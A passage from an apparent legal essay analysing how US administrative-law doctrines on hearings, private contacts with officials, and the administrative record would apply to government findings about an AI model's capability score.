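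A statute can require the government to publish its findings. The Department of Defense published its *Notice of Chinese military companies operating in the United States* (2026) in the Federal Register, and a 2024 amendment now requires the department to publish its reasons for listing each company. The EU's AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets.

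US agencies also have their own reason to publish orders. Under the Freedom of Information Act, an agency can't use an order as precedent against another company unless it has indexed the order and made it available, or the company actually knew its terms in time. If the agency kept Company A's order secret, it would have to justify the line of 20 again in Company B's case. Publishing the order would make it much harder for Company B to claim later that it didn't know where the line was.

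## The right to a hearing

Company A benefits from learning that the agency scored its model at 23 only if it can then dispute the score before someone able to change the decision. The Constitution's due process guarantee, the APA, and the statute the agency is applying can each give the company that chance. The constitutional law starts with the two Denver property cases that came up in *Safari Club*.

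### Paving bills and property values

Denver paved a street and divided the cost among the lots that benefited. The owners had 30 days to object in writing, and some filed eleven objections, including that the city had charged individual lots more than the paving was worth to them. The city council met in a special session without telling the owners, resolved that nobody had objected to how it had divided the cost, and confirmed the charges. State law barred the owners from raising the same objections later in court. In *Londoner v. City and County of Denver* (1908), the U.S. Supreme Court held that this violated due process. The owners had a right to support their objections "by argument however brief, and, if need be, by proof, however informal".

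The Court let the city decide to pave the street without a hearing, but required it to hear the owners before fixing what each one owed. Setting the threshold at 20 tasks is like deciding to pave the street, and finding that Company A's model scored 23 is like fixing what one owner owed.

Justice Holmes, who had dissented in *Londoner*, wrote the opinion seven years later in *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization of Colorado* (1915). In that case, the U.S. Supreme Court let state officials raise the valuation of all taxable property in Denver by 40 percent without hearing any owner. Holmes thought it impractical to give everyone a direct voice in a rule that covers more than a few people. He wrote that they are protected instead by "their power, immediate or remote, over those who make the rule". He distinguished *Londoner* because it concerned a small number of people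 who were "exceptionally affected, in each case upon individual grounds".

### A rule that covers one or two developers

A decision that affects only a few people usually rests on individual grounds, but a capability rule may not. If only Company A's model exceeds a threshold of 22 tasks, the rule affects one company, even though the agency may have chosen the threshold for entirely general reasons.

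Holmes's practical argument is weak here, because an agency could easily hear one or two developers. But later decisions put more weight on the grounds for the government's action than on the number of parties affected. In *United States v. Florida East Coast Railway Co.* (1973), the U.S. Supreme Court considered charges that railroads had to pay for using one another's boxcars. The Florida East Coast objected that the charges were unfair to railroads in its position. The Court answered that a rule can hurt some companies more than others and still be general, and that the government had not singled out any railroad for its own circumstances.

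In *Vermont Yankee* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court acknowledged that due process may sometimes require extra procedures even in rulemaking, if the agency makes a "quasi-judicial" determination that affects very few people on individual grounds. The Court didn't have to decide when those procedures are required.

For an AI rule, the right to a hearing would depend largely on how the agency chose the threshold. If it chose 22 after studying what models of that ability can do, Company A would probably get only a comment period, even if it were the only company above the threshold. If the agency chose 22 because it believed that Company A's model had scored 23, the rule would depend on a disputed fact about one company, and Company A would have a good argument that it should be allowed to contest that fact. The argument would be strongest against a regulation that named Company A's model.

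Even then, Company A would do better to ask for the test logs and time to respond to them than to ask for a trial. An agency could easily provide the logs and the time during the comment period.

### Why written comments usually suffice for a rule

The railroads in *Florida East Coast* also relied on a statute that let the Interstate Commerce Commission set the charges "after hearing". The Commission had published its tentative charges and given the railroads 60 days to reply in writing, but they wanted to present witnesses and argue in person. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the written exchange satisfied the statute's hearing requirement. So if Congress let an AI agency set thresholds "after hearing", written comments would probably be enough.

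In *Vermont Yankee*, the Supreme Court barred judges from adding procedures of their own. The Atomic Energy Commission wanted to set standard values for the environmental effects of reprocessing nuclear fuel and disposing of the waste, so that it wouldn't have to argue about them each time it licensed a power plant. It held a two-day hearing and took written comments from more than 40 people and organizations, but refused discovery (compulsory exchange of evidence) and cross-examination. The D.C. Circuit had struck down the resulting rule because it thought these procedures were inadequate.

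The U.S. Supreme Court reversed, reasoning that if judges could decide afterward which procedures would have been best, agencies would protect themselves by holding something close to a trial every time. It also rejected an environmental group's argument that courts should be able to demand more procedures when the issues are technical or of great public importance. So Company A couldn't insist on cross-examining the agency's scientists about the line of 20 just because AI is complicated and important.

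### When an order requires a trial-type hearing

A statute that requires a hearing "on the record" triggers formal adjudication. Many statutes require only a "hearing", and courts have changed their minds about whether an agency issuing an order under one of them must also use formal adjudication.

*Seacoast Anti-Pollution League v. Costle* (1978) concerned heated water from a planned nuclear plant in New Hampshire. The Clean Water Act required an "opportunity for public hearing". The First Circuit, the federal appeals court for most of New England, presumed that Congress meant a trial-type hearing unless something indicated otherwise. The D.C. Circuit rejected that presumption in *Chemical Waste Management v. EPA* (1989). The EPA had adopted informal procedures for certain hazardous-waste cleanup orders, and the court upheld them because they rested on a reasonable reading of an ambiguous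 statute. The First Circuit abandoned its presumption for the same reason in *Dominion Energy Brayton Point v. Johnson* (2006), a dispute about heated water from a Massachusetts power plant.

Both later decisions deferred to the agency's reading of the statute, a kind of deference the Supreme Court ended in 2024. The decisions still apply to the statutes they interpreted, but a court reading a new AI statute would have to decide for itself what "hearing" means. Moran's bill and the Kill Switch bill both require an opportunity for a hearing before a fine, so the question could come up under either. Congress could easily settle it in the text of the bills.

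Even if a statute requires a hearing on the record, Company A might not get a trial over its score. Section 554 of the APA exempts decisions that rest "solely on inspections, tests, or elections" from formal adjudication, on the theory that a good test is more reliable than testimony about it. An agency could argue that the exemption covers a decision based on a count of completed tasks. Company A would reply that the count also depends on disputed choices about time, tools and marking. That reply would be much weaker if a rule had fixed those choices, so an agency that sets its test by rule may have less need for trials afterward. No court has applied the exemption to an AI model.

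If formal adjudication does apply, Company A gets most of what it would have in a trial without a jury. The agency's leaders or an administrative law judge hear the evidence, and the agency normally has to prove its case if it is the one seeking the order. Company A can present witnesses and documents, answer the agency's evidence, and cross-examine as far as necessary for "a full and true disclosure of the facts". It can object to a proposed decision, and the final one must explain the findings on every important issue. (Whether the Constitution allows agencies to decide some of these cases before their own adjudicators at all is a separate and open question.)

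When a company applies for its first license, even a formal hearing could take place entirely on paper, because Section 556 lets the agency take all the evidence in writing if that doesn't harm the applicant.

### How little the APA adds otherwise

The invented statute doesn't mention a hearing, and in such cases the APA gives the company very little procedural protection. In *Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation v. LTV Corp.* (1990), a government corporation that insures private pensions had ordered LTV, a bankrupt steelmaker, to take back responsibility for its pension plans. A lower court held that the insurer should have shown LTV the material it was relying on and given LTV an adequate chance to offer contrary evidence. The Supreme Court disagreed, because section 555 sets the minimum requirements for informal adjudication and includes neither procedure, and *Vermont Yankee* bars judges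 from adding them.

Section 555 lets a company bring a lawyer if the agency compels it to appear, and requires the agency to finish within a reasonable time. Under the APA alone, then, officials could find that Company A's model scored 23 without looking at the company's own score of 18. But LTV had not claimed a violation of due process, so Company A could still make that claim under the Constitution.

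### Weighing a score of 23 against a score of 18

Company A would first have to show that the order takes away liberty or property. An order to stop selling a finished model probably does, and so does the withdrawal of a license. A duty to file reports is a harder case, and a company that is refused its first license often has no protected interest.

If it gets past that point, a court applies the balancing test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). George Eldridge had lost his disability benefits on the basis of medical reports and a questionnaire, and could get a hearing only afterward. The Supreme Court held that this procedure was enough. In *China Telecom (Americas) Corporation v. Federal Communications Commission* (2022), the D.C. Circuit restated the three factors: the private interest at stake, the risk of a mistake and the probable value of more procedure, and the government's interest,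 including the cost and delay of more procedure.

Company A's interest depends on what the finding requires it to do. Reporting incidents would be a modest burden, but if it has to take its main product off the market, it could lose a great deal of money and perhaps its lead over Company B. Eldridge would have received his missed benefits if he had won his later hearing, but the government probably wouldn't compensate Company A for lost sales.

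The risk of a mistake is high if the agency relies on one run. If the model's true average is 18 and it has the same chance of success on each task, it would still score 20 or more on about 32 percent of runs. The average of ten runs would reach 20 only about 2.5 percent of the time. Cross-examination would not reduce the risk of error that much, so the most valuable extra procedure here is to repeat the test.

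More runs won't help if the two sides tested the model differently. In that case, Company A needs the agency's logs, which would show what the model did on each task, how long it had, which tools it used and how the marker graded the result. The two sides could then compare their results on all 40 tasks and find where they disagree.

| Why the scores differ | What would settle it | Value of live testimony |
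|---|---|---|
| Chance | More runs under the same conditions | Almost none |
| The agency allowed more time or better tools | The logs, and the rule on test conditions if there is one | Low |
| The markers judged the same kind of answer differently | The answers and the marking guide, with a second marker who doesn't know the first grade | Moderate |
| Company A tested a weakened version, or an official helped the model | Logs, internal messages and the people involved | High |

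Live testimony is most useful when the outcome depends on whom to believe. In *Mathews*, the Court treated an oral hearing as less important where honesty was not in question. A short meeting between the two technical teams might be more useful than a day of cross-examination, because each could ask why the other set up a task the way it did. A hearing can also bring out a fact that nobody wrote down, such as, in *Heckler v. Campbell*, how much Carmen Campbell could lift.

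Sending the logs and waiting two weeks for an answer is a small burden on the government. The agency has a better objection if the tasks are secret, because the logs would reveal them. It could then show the logs only to a few people bound to secrecy, or stop using those tasks afterward.

Under these factors, Company A is probably entitled to the logs and a chance to reply in writing before an order takes its product off the market, but probably not to a trial-type hearing unless one side accuses the other of cheating.

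### Ralls and the unclassified evidence

National security changes this balance less than one might expect. Ralls, an American company owned by two Chinese nationals, bought four small companies that planned to build wind farms in Oregon, near a Navy site. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies that reviews foreign purchases, found a security threat. According to Justia's *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investments, et al.* (2014), CFIUS restricted access to the sites and halted construction, and the President then ordered Ralls to sell.

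Ralls had submitted evidence, answered questions and given officials a presentation, but the government had not told the company what evidence it was relying on. In *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014), the D.C. Circuit held that this participation was "plainly not enough", because Ralls couldn't address the government's concerns or rebut its facts without knowing them. Before prohibiting the purchase, the government had to inform the company of the action, show it the unclassified evidence and let it respond.

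The court required this even though the statute barred review of the President's decision itself and the court wasn't sure that a better process would have changed the result. The government could keep classified evidence secret, and the President did not have to disclose his thinking on sensitive questions. Four months later the government gave Ralls 3,487 pages of unclassified documents, according to vLex's *US Government Produces Unclassified Documents in Litigation Regarding CFIUS Review*, so a good deal of what it had withheld was apparently safe to share.

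By analogy, an AI agency would have to give Company A the unclassified parts of the test to satisfy due process, and frequent meetings alone wouldn't be enough. Anthropic similarly complained in June 2026 that it had received only "verbal evidence", despite almost daily talks with officials. But Anthropic would have had more trouble than Ralls in showing a protected interest, because Ralls already owned the wind-farm companies, and nobody has a vested right to export.

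A developer would also get much less under *Ralls* if the government classified the whole test, as Executive Order 14409 allows it to do for tests of cyber abilities. Company A might then receive a few pages of unclassified summary and have almost nothing to rebut.

### China Telecom and the hearing on paper

China Telecom (Americas), a subsidiary of a Chinese state-owned company, held authorizations from the FCC to carry telephone and internet traffic. In April 2020 several federal agencies recommended that the FCC revoke them on security grounds. The FCC ordered the company to explain why revocation proceedings shouldn't begin, and the company responded with a 72-page brief with 15 exhibits. The FCC began proceedings that December, took public comments and another 62 pages of argument from the company, and revoked the authorizations in November 2021.

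China Telecom wanted discovery and a live hearing before a neutral adjudicator. The statute prescribed no procedure for revoking these authorizations, and the FCC had adopted a policy of deciding cases in writing whenever written submissions could adequately resolve the factual disputes. Applying the *Mathews* factors, Judge Edwards found that the company had a significant interest in keeping its authorizations and that the government had a very strong interest in national security. But the D.C. Circuit found that more procedure would have added little, because the most important facts were undisputed. The company did not deny that it was ultimately owned by the Chinese government or that it had the technical ability to monitor and disrupt American communications. It objected to the conclusions the FCC drew from those facts, and live testimony would have done little to resolve that objection.

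The judges relied only on unclassified evidence to uphold the order, but they read the classified material privately to check that nothing in it might have helped the company. A court could do the same with secret test tasks, though judges would need expert help to recognize a badly marked answer.

In 2023, the D.C. Circuit rejected another Chinese-owned carrier's claim that it was entitled to an in-person hearing with cross-examination, according to Midpage's *Pacific Networks Corp. v. FCC*. In *China Unicom (Americas) Ops. v. FCC* (2024), the Ninth Circuit upheld a similar revocation by two votes to one.

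These decisions strongly support an AI agency's holding the hearing in writing, but Company A's case differs in that it denies the capability, whereas China Telecom admitted what it was capable of doing. An agency that ignored the score of 18, or refused to explain why its own test was better, could draw little support from *China Telecom*. The FCC also took about 19 months and held two full rounds of written argument, so an official who gave Company A 48 hours to answer a summary of the test could hardly claim to have followed the same procedure.

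### When the hearing can come afterward

Due process normally requires some chance to respond before the government acts, but courts allow it to act first in an emergency. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining and Reclamation Association* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a statute that let federal inspectors immediately stop mining that put the public in imminent danger. The mine operator could get a hearing soon afterward.

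*Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation v. Mallen* (1988) concerned an Iowa bank president whom regulators had suspended after a grand jury indicted him. The law gave him a hearing within 30 days of asking for one and a decision within 60 days after that. The Court accepted this delay, partly because the indictment showed that the suspension wasn't baseless. By analogy, an agency that wanted to stop a model immediately and hold the hearing later would have a stronger case if an independent evaluator had already confirmed the danger.

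To act before hearing from Company A, the agency would need some reason to believe that serious harm could occur in the week or two the company takes to read the logs and reply. A model that was already helping people attack hospitals would almost certainly justify acting that early, but a score of 23 on research tasks rarely would.

The later hearing must also be a real one. The FRONTIER Act's expedited hearing fits this pattern fairly well. The Kill Switch bill is more doubtful because it offers only reconsideration by the same official, who can refuse by not responding. A company could then lose its product and get no answer to its evidence until the case reached an appeals court.

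In *Mallen*, the Court accepted a wait of up to 90 days for a bank official facing criminal charges. A hearing after 90 days would be much less useful to a developer whose rivals are only a few months behind, so a court might well expect the agency to move faster.

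## Private contacts with the deciding officials

An ex parte contact is a communication with the deciding officials about the merits that the other participants don't see. For example, Company B's chief executive might tell the deciding official over dinner that Company A's model is dangerous. Company A's right to see the test logs then protects it much less. Whether the contact is legal depends heavily on the form of the capability determination. The dinner is ordinary lobbying if the official is choosing a threshold for every developer, but it is more like a litigant meeting privately with the judge if the official is deciding whether Company A's model scored 23.

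### Formal adjudication

Congress added the APA's strictest rule on private contacts, section 557(d), in 1976. It applies only when a statute requires a trial-type hearing. Under the text at the National Archives, no "interested person outside the agency" may communicate privately about the merits with anyone likely to be involved in the decision, and those officials may not start such a communication either. An official who sends or receives one must put it on the public record, or a memo of it if it was spoken. If a party knowingly broke the rule, the agency can require that party to explain why it shouldn't lose its claim as a result.

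The ban starts no later than when the agency announces the hearing, or earlier for someone who knows that an announcement is coming. Company B could therefore usually send the agency the complaint that starts the case.

Section 554(d) of the U.S. Code's *Title 5* bars agency employees who investigate or prosecute a case from supervising the official who hears the evidence, and from advising on the decision except openly as witnesses or lawyers. If the agency's laboratory ran the 40 tasks to build a case against Company A, the laboratory's staff would probably count as investigators. They could testify about the score of 23, but they couldn't privately help the judge decide whether to believe it. These limits don't apply to applications for a first license, or to the heads of the agency, who may approve an investigation and later decide the case.

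Company A could lose all this protection if a court applied the exemption for decisions that rest solely on tests, because the exemption would remove the trial-type hearing and, normally, the restrictions on private contacts that come with it.

### A dinner during the air traffic controllers' case

In August 1981 the air traffic controllers' union went on strike illegally, and the government asked the Federal Labor Relations Authority to end the union's right to represent the controllers. While the case was pending, the Secretary of Transportation telephoned two of the Authority's three members to ask for a quick decision. Albert Shanker, who led a teachers' union, arranged a dinner with one of them, Leon Applewhaite, to argue against such a severe penalty. The dinner became known after another member's lawyer contacted the FBI, and the court reviewing the case ordered a special hearing on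 every private contact.

In *Professional Air Traffic Controllers Organization v. Federal Labor Relations Authority* (*PATCO*, D.C. Cir. 1982), Judge Edwards held that Shanker was an "interested person" even though he was not a party. The term covers anyone whose interest is greater than the general public's, and Shanker had campaigned publicly for the controllers. Edwards called it "a mockery of justice" to suggest that anyone may approach decision makers about the merits of a pending case. The Secretary's calls were harder to judge, because asking about timing is allowed but can also be a subtle way to apply pressure.

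The court still upheld the Authority's decision. Improper contacts make a decision voidable, meaning a court may set it aside but doesn't have to. Edwards considered how serious the contacts were, whether they influenced the result, whether the person responsible benefited, whether the other side could respond, and whether starting again would be useful. Shanker had made no threats or promises, the union he supported lost, and it had already made the same arguments openly.

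A private dinner between Company B and the official who then ruled against Company A would look much worse. Company B would have gained from the decision, and Company A would have had no chance to answer what was said there. To object, though, Company A would first have to find out about the dinner.

### The White House and the God Squad

The Endangered Species Committee, a group of high-level officials, can exempt federal projects from the Endangered Species Act. In May 1992 it exempted 13 timber sales in Oregon. The Associated Press and Reuters had reported, citing two anonymous officials, that the White House had summoned at least three members and pressed them to vote for the exemption. The Committee neither admitted nor denied this.

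In *Portland Audubon Society v. Endangered Species Committee* (1993), the government argued that any private contacts between the White House and the Committee would have been lawful, because the President leads the executive branch and so is not an outsider. The Ninth Circuit disagreed in an opinion by Judge Reinhardt. Congress had given the decision to the Committee, not the President, and required it to decide on the record after a hearing. The President and his staff were therefore "outside the agency", and their influence was a reason to apply the ban on private contacts to them. The court sent the case back for an administrative law judge to find out what contacts, if any, had taken place.

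A court might be less willing to reach that result now. Reinhardt relied partly on *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that protected some agencies from presidential control. The Supreme Court has since taken a broader view of the President's power over agencies, for instance in *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020). Reinhardt's opinion, like *Ford Motor*, also doesn't bind the federal courts in Washington, D.C.

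### Lobbying over a rule

Congress did not extend section 557(d) to informal rulemaking, but for a time the D.C. Circuit imposed its own limits. In *Sangamon Valley Television Corp. v. United States* (1959), it set aside a Federal Communications Commission (FCC) decision on where to assign a television channel because interested companies had lobbied the commissioners privately. The FCC had used rulemaking, but the court saw a contest between "conflicting private claims to a valuable privilege" and required the same fairness as in an adjudication. A court might treat an AI rule the same way if the rule's main effect were to choose between two developers, for example by setting the threshold at 22 tasks to stop Company A's model and spare Company B's.

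The D.C. Circuit went further in *Home Box Office Inc v. Federal Communications Commission* (1977), a dispute over FCC limits on the programs that cable companies could charge viewers to watch. G. William Frick, a lawyer at the Environmental Protection Agency, described the final drafting of those limits as "a veritable circus of unpublicized informal contacts". The judges held that officials should refuse private discussions once an agency has proposed a rule, and should disclose any that happen anyway.

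The same court soon declined to apply this broad restriction to general policymaking, and in *Vermont Yankee* the Supreme Court told judges to stop adding procedures. After the comment period closed for its 1979 limits on sulfur dioxide from coal-fired power plants, the EPA held a series of meetings with outsiders and other officials. It kept no public record of the 30 April meeting with the President and White House staff, and the Environmental Defense Fund argued that this made the rule unlawful.

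The D.C. Circuit upheld the rule in *Sierra Club v. Costle* (1981). The judges reasoned that unelected officials who make general policy should be accessible to the people who must obey it, and that the President needs to supervise those officials. They also thought informal contacts help an agency get information and let companies plan ahead.

But the court set limits. The Clean Air Act barred the EPA from basing the rule on information that was not in its public file, whoever had supplied it. In a case about one company's rights, due process might require officials to record even a conversation with the President. Pressure from members of Congress can also invalidate a decision if it makes the agency act for reasons that the statute doesn't allow. The court gave the example of a congressman who had threatened to withhold money for Washington's subway until the Transportation Secretary approved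 a bridge.

The court in *Costle* did not decide whether White House staff may act as "conduits" for companies that want to give an agency their views without leaving a record. The Justice Department had warned that this may be improper and recommended that White House economic advisers summarize outsiders' comments for the public file.

By analogy, Company B could meet agency officials and the President's advisers a week before the final AI rule to argue that the threshold should be 25 tasks. But to use new test data from Company B, the agency would generally have to publish the data and might have to reopen the comment period.

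Agencies can impose stricter rules on themselves. A 1977 EPA policy, quoted by the court in *Costle*, allowed meetings after a proposal but required officials to file a written summary of the significant points, even for telephone calls. The FCC has a category of "permit-but-disclose" proceedings, in which people may talk privately to officials if they disclose the contact. This category includes some investigations of the rates that companies charge (Federal Register, 1997), so an agency can also use it outside general policymaking. The FCC also restricts contacts once a matter is on the agenda of a coming meeting. *Amendment of the Commission's Ex Parte Rules and Other Procedural Rules* (2010) proposed further reforms to make the FCC's decisions more transparent.

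### The gap at informal adjudication

An order under the invented statute would probably come from informal adjudication, where the APA has no general ban on private contacts. The ban in section 557(d) doesn't apply, and neither does the separation of investigators from decision makers in section 554(d). The scientist who ran the 40 tasks could draft the order, and Company B could telephone the official who signs it. This is odd because the official is judging one company, much as in *PATCO*, but under looser rules.

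Due process fills part of the gap. If the order takes away a protected interest, *Ralls* and *Hesai* suggest that Company A must see the unclassified evidence against it, including evidence that came from Company B. But a private conversation could worsen an official's opinion of the model without supplying any evidence to disclose. Company A would have a better claim to know about the conversation if the order in effect chose between the two companies, because *Costle* accepted that due process can justify insulating officials from private contacts in such disputes.

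Before its first case, the agency could close most of the gap by adopting a "permit-but-disclose" rule, which allows private contacts but requires their disclosure. Courts usually hold agencies to their own binding procedural rules, so Company A could then enforce it. Congress could impose the same requirement by statute.

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, in the text at the U.S. House of Representatives, has no rule on private contacts about emergency orders. It provides for a hearing but doesn't require a decision "on the record", so the ban on private contacts in section 557(d) of the Administrative Procedure Act probably wouldn't apply. Section 8 also lets the Secretary of Commerce choose the hearing officer and doesn't exclude people who investigated the developer. The bill requires the private organizations that verify developers' safety to be independent of the AI industry, but section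 8 doesn't stop a developer's rival from contacting the Secretary privately.

The developer's right to see the information behind the order should cover a rival's evidence if the Secretary used it, but perhaps not a call that the Secretary claimed to have ignored. Section 8 also wouldn't stop the President from privately urging the Secretary to act.

The Kill Switch bill's emergency orders would fall into the same gap. Section 557(d) would cover fines under that bill or Moran's only if a court decided that the fines require a trial-type hearing. Moran's bill would set its thresholds through rulemaking, where private contacts are generally lawful, including the bill's consultations with developers.

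### The reported Amazon contact

The June 2026 letter to Anthropic shows why this gap matters. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised concerns with the White House that led to the letter. Amazon was reportedly also the "trusted partner" in David Sacks's account. Rozenshtein notes that Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power.

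The seriousness of the jailbreak is disputed, and the reports leave open exactly what Jassy told the White House, whether he asked for any restriction, and how much of the conversation reached Commerce Secretary Lutnick. Amazon's investment in Anthropic gave it a reason to oppose a shutdown of Anthropic's products, so there is no good basis for assuming that Jassy was trying to hurt Anthropic. His motive wouldn't matter under section 557(d), though. A major investor and supplier clearly has a greater interest than the general public.

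Here is how each form would probably have treated the contact, assuming that the press reports are right:

| Form | Could Jassy raise the concern privately? | What would Anthropic learn? |
|---|---|---|
| **Formal adjudication** | Yes, before the ban began. Afterward, neither Amazon nor, under *Portland Audubon*, White House staff could privately discuss the merits with the deciding officials. | Amazon's evidence, if the agency relied on it at the hearing, and the substance of any prohibited contact. |
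| **Informal rulemaking** | Generally yes, even after the proposal, subject to the agency's own rules. *Costle* left open whether the White House could pass on Amazon's views without a record. | The important data behind the rule, but not necessarily who had lobbied for it. |
| **Informal adjudication** | Yes, unless due process, an agency rule or another statute prevented it. | The unclassified evidence behind the order, if Anthropic had a protected interest. |
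| **The actual export-control letter** | Yes, as far as the APA is concerned, because Congress exempted export controls from these provisions. | Whatever officials chose to reveal, unless Anthropic won a constitutional claim. |

No legal form would clearly have prohibited the first warning. That seems right, because a government that wants to learn about dangerous models should make it easy for companies to report jailbreaks quickly. The more important difference is that in a formal case, Anthropic could then have challenged Amazon's test at the hearing and perhaps questioned the people who ran it. In June it instead had to respond to a letter that gave no details of the jailbreak.

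Proving an improper contact would also have been hard. In *Portland Audubon*, the environmental groups got a hearing with two press reports and a sworn statement from their lawyer, whose own sources had confirmed the reports. In *Costle*, the judges refused to find unlawful pressure based on one newspaper article about a senator's "hints". A company with only the Journal's report would fall somewhere between the two, and would have a better chance in a formal case.

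### Talking to the developer

Strict rules could also keep officials from talking to the company that knows most about the model. If the government had cut off its almost daily talks with Anthropic in June to avoid appearing to favor the company, the restrictions might well have lasted longer than 18 days.

Formal adjudication leaves some room for such talks. The ban in section 557(d) covers only contacts with people involved in the decision, so Company A's engineers could still meet government testers who have no part in it. They could also meet the deciding official if all the parties had reasonable notice, since the meeting would then not be ex parte. The U.S. Code also requires agencies to consider settlement offers when time and the public interest permit.

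Keeping investigators separate from the officials who advise on the decision is harder inside the agency. Suppose only five government scientists understand the 40 tasks well enough to judge a disputed score. If three of them investigate Company A, only two are left to advise. Edwards accepted in *PATCO* that some accidental overlap is probably unavoidable in a small agency. The FRONTIER Act favors expertise over separation. It requires the Secretary to consult the Under Secretary for AI Security before making a finding, even though the Under Secretary would also oversee the developer's verifier.

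For most orders, a rule requiring officials to disclose private contacts would probably work better than a ban on such contacts. Officials could talk to Company A every day, and to Company B or Amazon when those companies had something to report, but would have to record who spoke, when, and any new facts or arguments. Company A would get the entries relevant to its case before the decision, or within a few days of an emergency order, with other companies' trade secrets removed. Its customers and rivals could see a shorter public version and use it to check whether Company A had won better terms in private than the agency would offer anyone else.

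## The record on which the decision rests

A log of private contacts would become part of the administrative record, the materials before the agency when it decided. A court reviewing a capability determination normally considers little outside that record.

In notice-and-comment rulemaking, the record is compiled mostly in public. The agency opens a docket, usually online, and files its proposal and the studies behind it. Developers and others add comments, and the agency adds the final rule with its answers. In a formal adjudication, section 556(e) of the APA makes the transcript, the exhibits and the papers filed in the case the exclusive record. If the officials rely on a fact from outside that record, Company A can ask for a chance to rebut it.

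The APA doesn't require an agency to keep an organized file for an informal order. If Company A sues, the agency's staff go back through test reports, memos and correspondence, collect what the deciding official had, and certify it to the court. So the agency initially decides which of its papers the judge will see.

### An order stands on the reasons the agency gave

The Supreme Court decided the *Chenery* dispute twice. The Securities and Exchange Commission had based its first order on court decisions that didn't support the order, and *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943) limited how the Commission could defend an order. The 1947 decision let the Commission make policy by order.

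In court, the Commission offered a better argument, that its long experience with reorganizations had shown how much control managers have over the timing and terms. The justices refused to uphold the order on that ground because the Commission had not relied on it when it issued the order.

Unlike agencies, lower courts and legislatures don't have their decisions judged only on the reasons they gave. An appeals court will affirm a lower court that reached the right result for the wrong reason, and Stack (2007) points out in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* that the Supreme Court regularly upholds statutes on grounds Congress never stated. Justice Frankfurter explained the difference by comparing an agency to a jury. If a result depends on a judgment that Congress gave to the agency alone, a court can't make it for the agency.

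Suppose the order against Company A rests on the score of 23, and the company proves in court that the agency gave the model 12 hours per task when its own procedure allowed 8. The government's lawyers might answer that even a score of 18 would be alarming, because the model completed the hardest tasks. That could be a good reason for a new order, but the court couldn't uphold this one on that basis. The same principle applies to the explanation an agency publishes with a rule.

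### The file behind an informal order

The Secretary of Transportation approved a stretch of interstate highway through a park in Memphis, although Congress allowed this only if there was no "feasible and prudent" alternative. He made no formal findings. When local citizens sued, the government defended the decision with affidavits written for the lawsuit, and the lower courts relied on them.

In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), the Supreme Court called the affidavits defending the Secretary of Transportation's approval of a highway route after-the-fact rationalizations, and sent the case back for review on "the full administrative record that was before the Secretary". Because that record might not show why he had approved the route, the trial court could make officials testify about their reasons. Where officials wrote findings at the time of the decision, a challenger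 must make a "strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior" before questioning them. An AI agency that doesn't want its scientists to have to testify should therefore write down its reasons when it signs the order.

Those reasons can be short. The Comptroller of the Currency refused to let a group open a bank in Hartsville, South Carolina, and explained his decision in two letters. In the second, he wrote that he couldn't reach a favorable conclusion on whether the area needed another bank. An appeals court found this explanation so inadequate that it ordered a trial at which both sides would present their evidence afresh.

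The Supreme Court reversed that order in *Camp v. Pitts* (1973). The Comptroller's explanation "may have been curt", but it gave the reason for his decision, and the trial court had to judge that reason on "the administrative record already in existence". The judge could ask the Comptroller for more explanation if necessary. If the record didn't support the finding, the judge had to send the matter back to the Comptroller rather than hold a trial.

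By analogy, Company A couldn't ask a judge to rerun the 40 tasks. It would need to put its score of 18 and the supporting logs in the agency's file before the decision. A court could uphold even a two-paragraph order if the file supported it.

If the APA had applied, the June 2026 letter to Anthropic would have been hard to defend even under this lenient standard, because it gave no facts. A judge can review a spoken explanation only if someone writes it down.

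An incomplete file is harder for a company to detect. Suppose the agency ran the tasks three times and got 23, 19 and 17. The average is 19.7, just under the threshold, but a file with only the first run shows a model three tasks above it. If the deciding official saw all three results, all three belong in the record. If a scientist passed on only the 23, the agency might argue that the other two never reached the official. *Kent County v. EPA* (1992) would give Company A some support for demanding that they be added. In that case, the D.C. Circuit made the EPA add internal documents showing what its own experts thought about the central question, although nothing suggested that the agency had left them out on purpose. But Company A would first need some reason to suspect that the other runs existed.

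### When the stated reason is not the real one

In 2018 the Secretary of Commerce decided to ask about citizenship on the 2020 census. He said the Justice Department had requested the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act. After opponents sued, the government agreed that its record was incomplete and added more than 12,000 pages of internal material.

The new pages showed a different sequence of events, which the Supreme Court described in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). The Secretary had begun working to add the question about a week after taking office. His policy director didn't know why he wanted it but thought his own job was to "find the best rationale". Commerce staff first asked the Department of Homeland Security and another part of the Justice Department to request the data. The Secretary himself then contacted the Attorney General, and Commerce staff helped with the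 Justice Department's letter requesting the data.

In Department of Commerce v. New York (2019), the Supreme Court held that the evidence could support the Commerce Secretary's decision to ask about citizenship on the census. But a majority sent the matter back because the only reason he gave "seems to have been contrived". Officials may also have political motives and unstated reasons, but the reason they state has to be genuine.

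Justice Thomas, joined by two others, objected that the Court had never before invalidated an agency's action solely because it doubted the agency's sincerity. He feared "an endless morass of discovery", since opponents of any controversial decision can allege bad motives. So far, the limits in the majority opinion answer much of this worry. The majority called the circumstances unusual and said courts should rarely examine such an extensive record of an informal decision.

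Suppose officials were angry with Company A over a government contract and tried three other tests before finding one that put its model over the threshold. Their anger alone wouldn't invalidate the order if they also believed the test result. Company A would need evidence that the capability played no real part in the decision, and such evidence is usually in internal messages that agencies leave out of the record. Judge Lin could find an apparent pretext in Anthropic's supply-chain case partly because a risk assessment was written after Hegseth had announced the outcome.

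### Showing the data to people who comment

An agency making a rule must also normally publish the important technical data behind its proposal in time for people to criticize it, a requirement that informal orders mostly lack. The leading case is *Portland Cement Association v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), about limits on air pollution from new cement plants. Brooker (2016), in *Taking the Path Less Travelled*, recounts that the EPA proposed the limits in August 1971 and adopted them that December, but didn't release details of at least one of the tests behind them until the following April. The D.C. Circuit held that an agency shouldn't base a rule on critical data "known only to the agency".

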